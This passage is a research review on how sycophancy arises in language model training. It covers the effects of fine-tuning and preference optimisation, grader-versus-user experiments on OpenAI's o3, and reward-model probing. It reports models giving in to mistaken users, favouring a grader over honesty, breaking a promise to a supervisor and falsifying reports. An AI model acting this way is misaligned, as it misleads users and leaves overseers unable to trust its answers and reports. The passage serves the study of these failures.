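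The researchers report that the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. This figure understates the effect of preference training on the opinion test, where a model that ignored the user would still score 50%. Counting only the part above 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later score before preference training. Some of the example replies also came from other models that had been through preference training, so raters' preferences may have entered during fine-tuning.

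The study also scored the training data along a sycophancy direction. The example replies and the preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example replies. The researchers take this as evidence that most exposure to sycophancy comes from training on example replies. However, in preference training, models learn from the difference between chosen and rejected replies rather than their average. Chosen replies scored higher than rejected ones in all three models, as we would expect if the preference data pushed towards sycophancy.

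In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement over where sycophancy starts. They tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and separately measured two quantities that an answer-change rate combines. The lead is the model's log-odds of its own answer over the answer a user will suggest, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

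Training after the base stage made the leads 2 to 20 times as large. A trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its base version, even if the user's remark moves it just as much. Users' remarks already moved the base models substantially, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. But just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. Much of a stated belief's influence may therefore come from the answer appearing in the prompt, with little due to anyone believing it.

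Giving in during a conversation had a different origin and began with the fine-tuning on example replies. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every later version abandoned them more often. If the user's reply named a wrong answer, the later versions adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo-2 changed even its most confident answers.

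### Sycophancy from neutral-looking preferences

Preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to the user but made OLMo 3 more likely to. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) investigates why OLMo 3's rate rose. The tests used 1,000 easy questions that every model answered correctly, followed by 11 kinds of challenge that named no alternative answer. OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time before its preference stage and 32% after it.

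The preference data doesn't reward agreement with mistaken users. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a user's true premise, that reply was the chosen one 87.3% of the time. For a false premise, the figure was 10.6%. In the two-weight example, this gives

$$a + t = \ln\frac{0.873}{0.127} \approx 1.93, \qquad a - t = \ln\frac{0.106}{0.894} \approx -2.13,$$

so $a \approx -0.1$ and $t \approx 2.0$. A reward model with these weights would strongly favour truth and give agreement slightly less than nothing, yet the trained model became more sycophantic. Nor could it have copied the behaviour from examples. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was typically asking for an update that the model had missed.

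Blank and colleagues trace the increase to which models wrote the replies. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen reply, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. OLMo's method, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen replies relative to rejected ones. If one model $C$ writes all the chosen replies and another model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

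$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

This training rewards any behavior that $C$ shows more often than $R$, including behavior that never appears in the data. The large Qwen model gave in about 22 times as often as the small one on the same questions.

When they trained OLMo on this half of the data alone, it gave in more than a third of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels cut the rate to 0.6% but also made the model much worse at answering questions. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Tülu's preference data came from a mixed pool of models. When the researchers replaced those models' replies with ones from the two Qwen models, Tülu gave in 27% of the time, up from 11% before preference training.

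Larger models gave in more often within some families, so the student might instead be learning from a gap in ability. Two pairs of teachers can help separate these explanations, and they point in opposite directions:

| Chosen replies from | Rejected replies from | More sycophantic teacher | Student's rate (12.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 32B | Chosen | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | Chosen, slightly | 6.6% |

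The OLMo-2 pair supports Blank and colleagues' explanation, because the weaker but more sycophantic teacher made the student more sycophantic. In the Qwen pair, the student's rate moved the other way. The two Qwen teachers differed little in sycophancy (6.7% and 5.3%), so something else about them may have mattered more.

In either case, this increase did not come from raters rewarding agreement with users, and the three-step extractability argument does not describe it. The increase also appeared only when the user challenged an answer without offering an alternative. When the user named a wrong option, OLMo 3 adopted it 97% of the time both before and after preference training. This helps explain why *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which used more forceful rebuttals, found only a small change in the same model.

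### The user and the grader

In training, a model earns approval from a grader, who need not be the user. Three policies that all say "Canberra" when everyone is right come apart when the user or the grader is wrong:

| User believes | Grader believes | Follows the user | Follows the grader | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |
| Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
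| Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |

If the grader knows the answer, following the grader looks like honesty. We can tell the two apart only when the grader is wrong, as with the direct translator and the human simulator.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even if the rater knows it is wrong, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. They conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because the user and the grader then always hold the same belief. The margins for invalid claims partly fit this conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies in their own conversations. But the three datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions.

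An automated grader doesn't share the user's misconceptions, but its instructions can still reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained Llama 3.2 3B using rubrics for 20 such values, and again using rubrics for the opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% for the values and 36.9% for their opposites, and it was higher for the value than for its opposite in all 20 cases. The researchers had picked these values because the values seemed likely to produce sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

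### Setting the grader against the user in o3

Researchers can tell whether a model follows the grader or the user only when the two want different things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set up this conflict for versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers describing what each party wants, because a model might recognise a test if the prompt stated those preferences.

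In one experiment, the documents told one copy of the model that the grader rewards a certain coding style $f$, such as double quotation marks, and that users prefer the alternative. Documents for a second copy reversed this. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use style $f$, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The reversal matters because a model told only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it, and use the style to please them.

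The researchers repeated this for three coding styles and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader over each other party grew from the early to the late versions. In pairings without the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap changed little.

The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but can finish its task only by breaking the promise.

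| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The documents always gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version was mostly honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and mostly dishonest when it believed only the leadership did. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

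Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to serve the grader, users or leadership. The method usually identified the party each version was trained to serve. But for the version trained to serve users, it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests, so it may underestimate how much a model follows users.

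These results are a problem for a theory based on user beliefs. If training mainly strengthened the tendency to follow the user, the later versions should have moved towards users in the pairings without the grader, and they didn't. But o3's training run used automatic graders on tasks such as coding, where a user's opinion seldom affects the reward. The documents also described preferences about what the model should do, not beliefs about facts such as the capital of Australia. The experiments therefore don't show what training on human raters' choices would do.

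The theory could still hold if it treats the user's stated view as a predictor of what the grader will reward. That view predicts the reward very well when users grade their own conversations, but is no help when the grader has an answer key. Training would then favour the user's view because it is easy to read and predicts the reward, but only as long as the grader's judgement follows it. The grader's view is often unstated, so the model has to infer it, and inferred beliefs are harder for probes to read than stated ones.

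Models seem to represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish training environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were hard. The difference grew during training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is evidence that information about the grading process can be decoded and influences behaviour, but it doesn't compare how easily that information can be decoded with how easily a user's belief can.

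### Correcting feedback for what evaluators believe

If a model's activations reveal what an evaluator believes, developers could also use this to train more honest models. Suppose a rater asked for Australia's capital chooses "Sydney" over "Canberra". If developers take the choice at face value, it lowers their estimate of $t$, the reward for truth. But if they know that the rater thinks Sydney is the capital, the choice is evidence that the rater wants true answers and is mistaken about this one. They can then fit $t$ using what the rater believed, and apply it to what is actually true.

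Modelling raters' beliefs matters most for work that people can't check properly. A rater may approve of a program written by an AI system because they wrongly believe it passed its tests. With a model of the rater's beliefs, the approval counts in favour of programs that work rather than programs that only look finished. One preliminary proposal is to take those beliefs from the internal representations of a language model adapted to mimic raters. The modelled beliefs may not need to be exact if they are broad enough to cover what raters actually believe.

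The correction can't resolve every case. If the user and the rater both believe that Sydney is the capital, the rater's choice of "Sydney" could reflect a wish to reward truth or a wish to please the user. The two-weight example has the same ambiguity when everyone is right. In both examples, only cases in which the beliefs differ can resolve the ambiguity. Developers would also have to infer most raters' beliefs, since preference datasets usually record only their choices. Even if developers knew exactly what each rater believed, they would still need a separate signal for truth to apply the corrected reward.

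### Has anyone linked extractability to sycophancy after training?

No published study appears to have measured how easily a probe can read the user's view and the truth before preference training, then tested whether the difference predicts sycophancy afterwards. Cruz and colleagues linked how easily a feature can be extracted to what a model learns from rewards, but they used features planted in the text. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes do worse on sycophantic answers after post-training, but this doesn't show whether probe results from before training predict sycophancy.

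The closest work on reward models is *One Bias After Another* (2026). It used a probe to find a direction separating replies that agree with a user's suggested answer from replies that don't, then removed that direction from five reward models. It measured how often a reward model switched from favouring the right answer to favouring the user's wrong one. Across four sets of questions, removing the direction significantly reduced switching in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. In one Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, the switching rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set. In a model from AllenAI, the rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on maths problems. So reward models contain a readable agreement signal that often affects their scores, but the experiment doesn't compare how many labels a probe needs to detect agreement with how many it needs to detect truth, or train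 a language model on the altered rewards.
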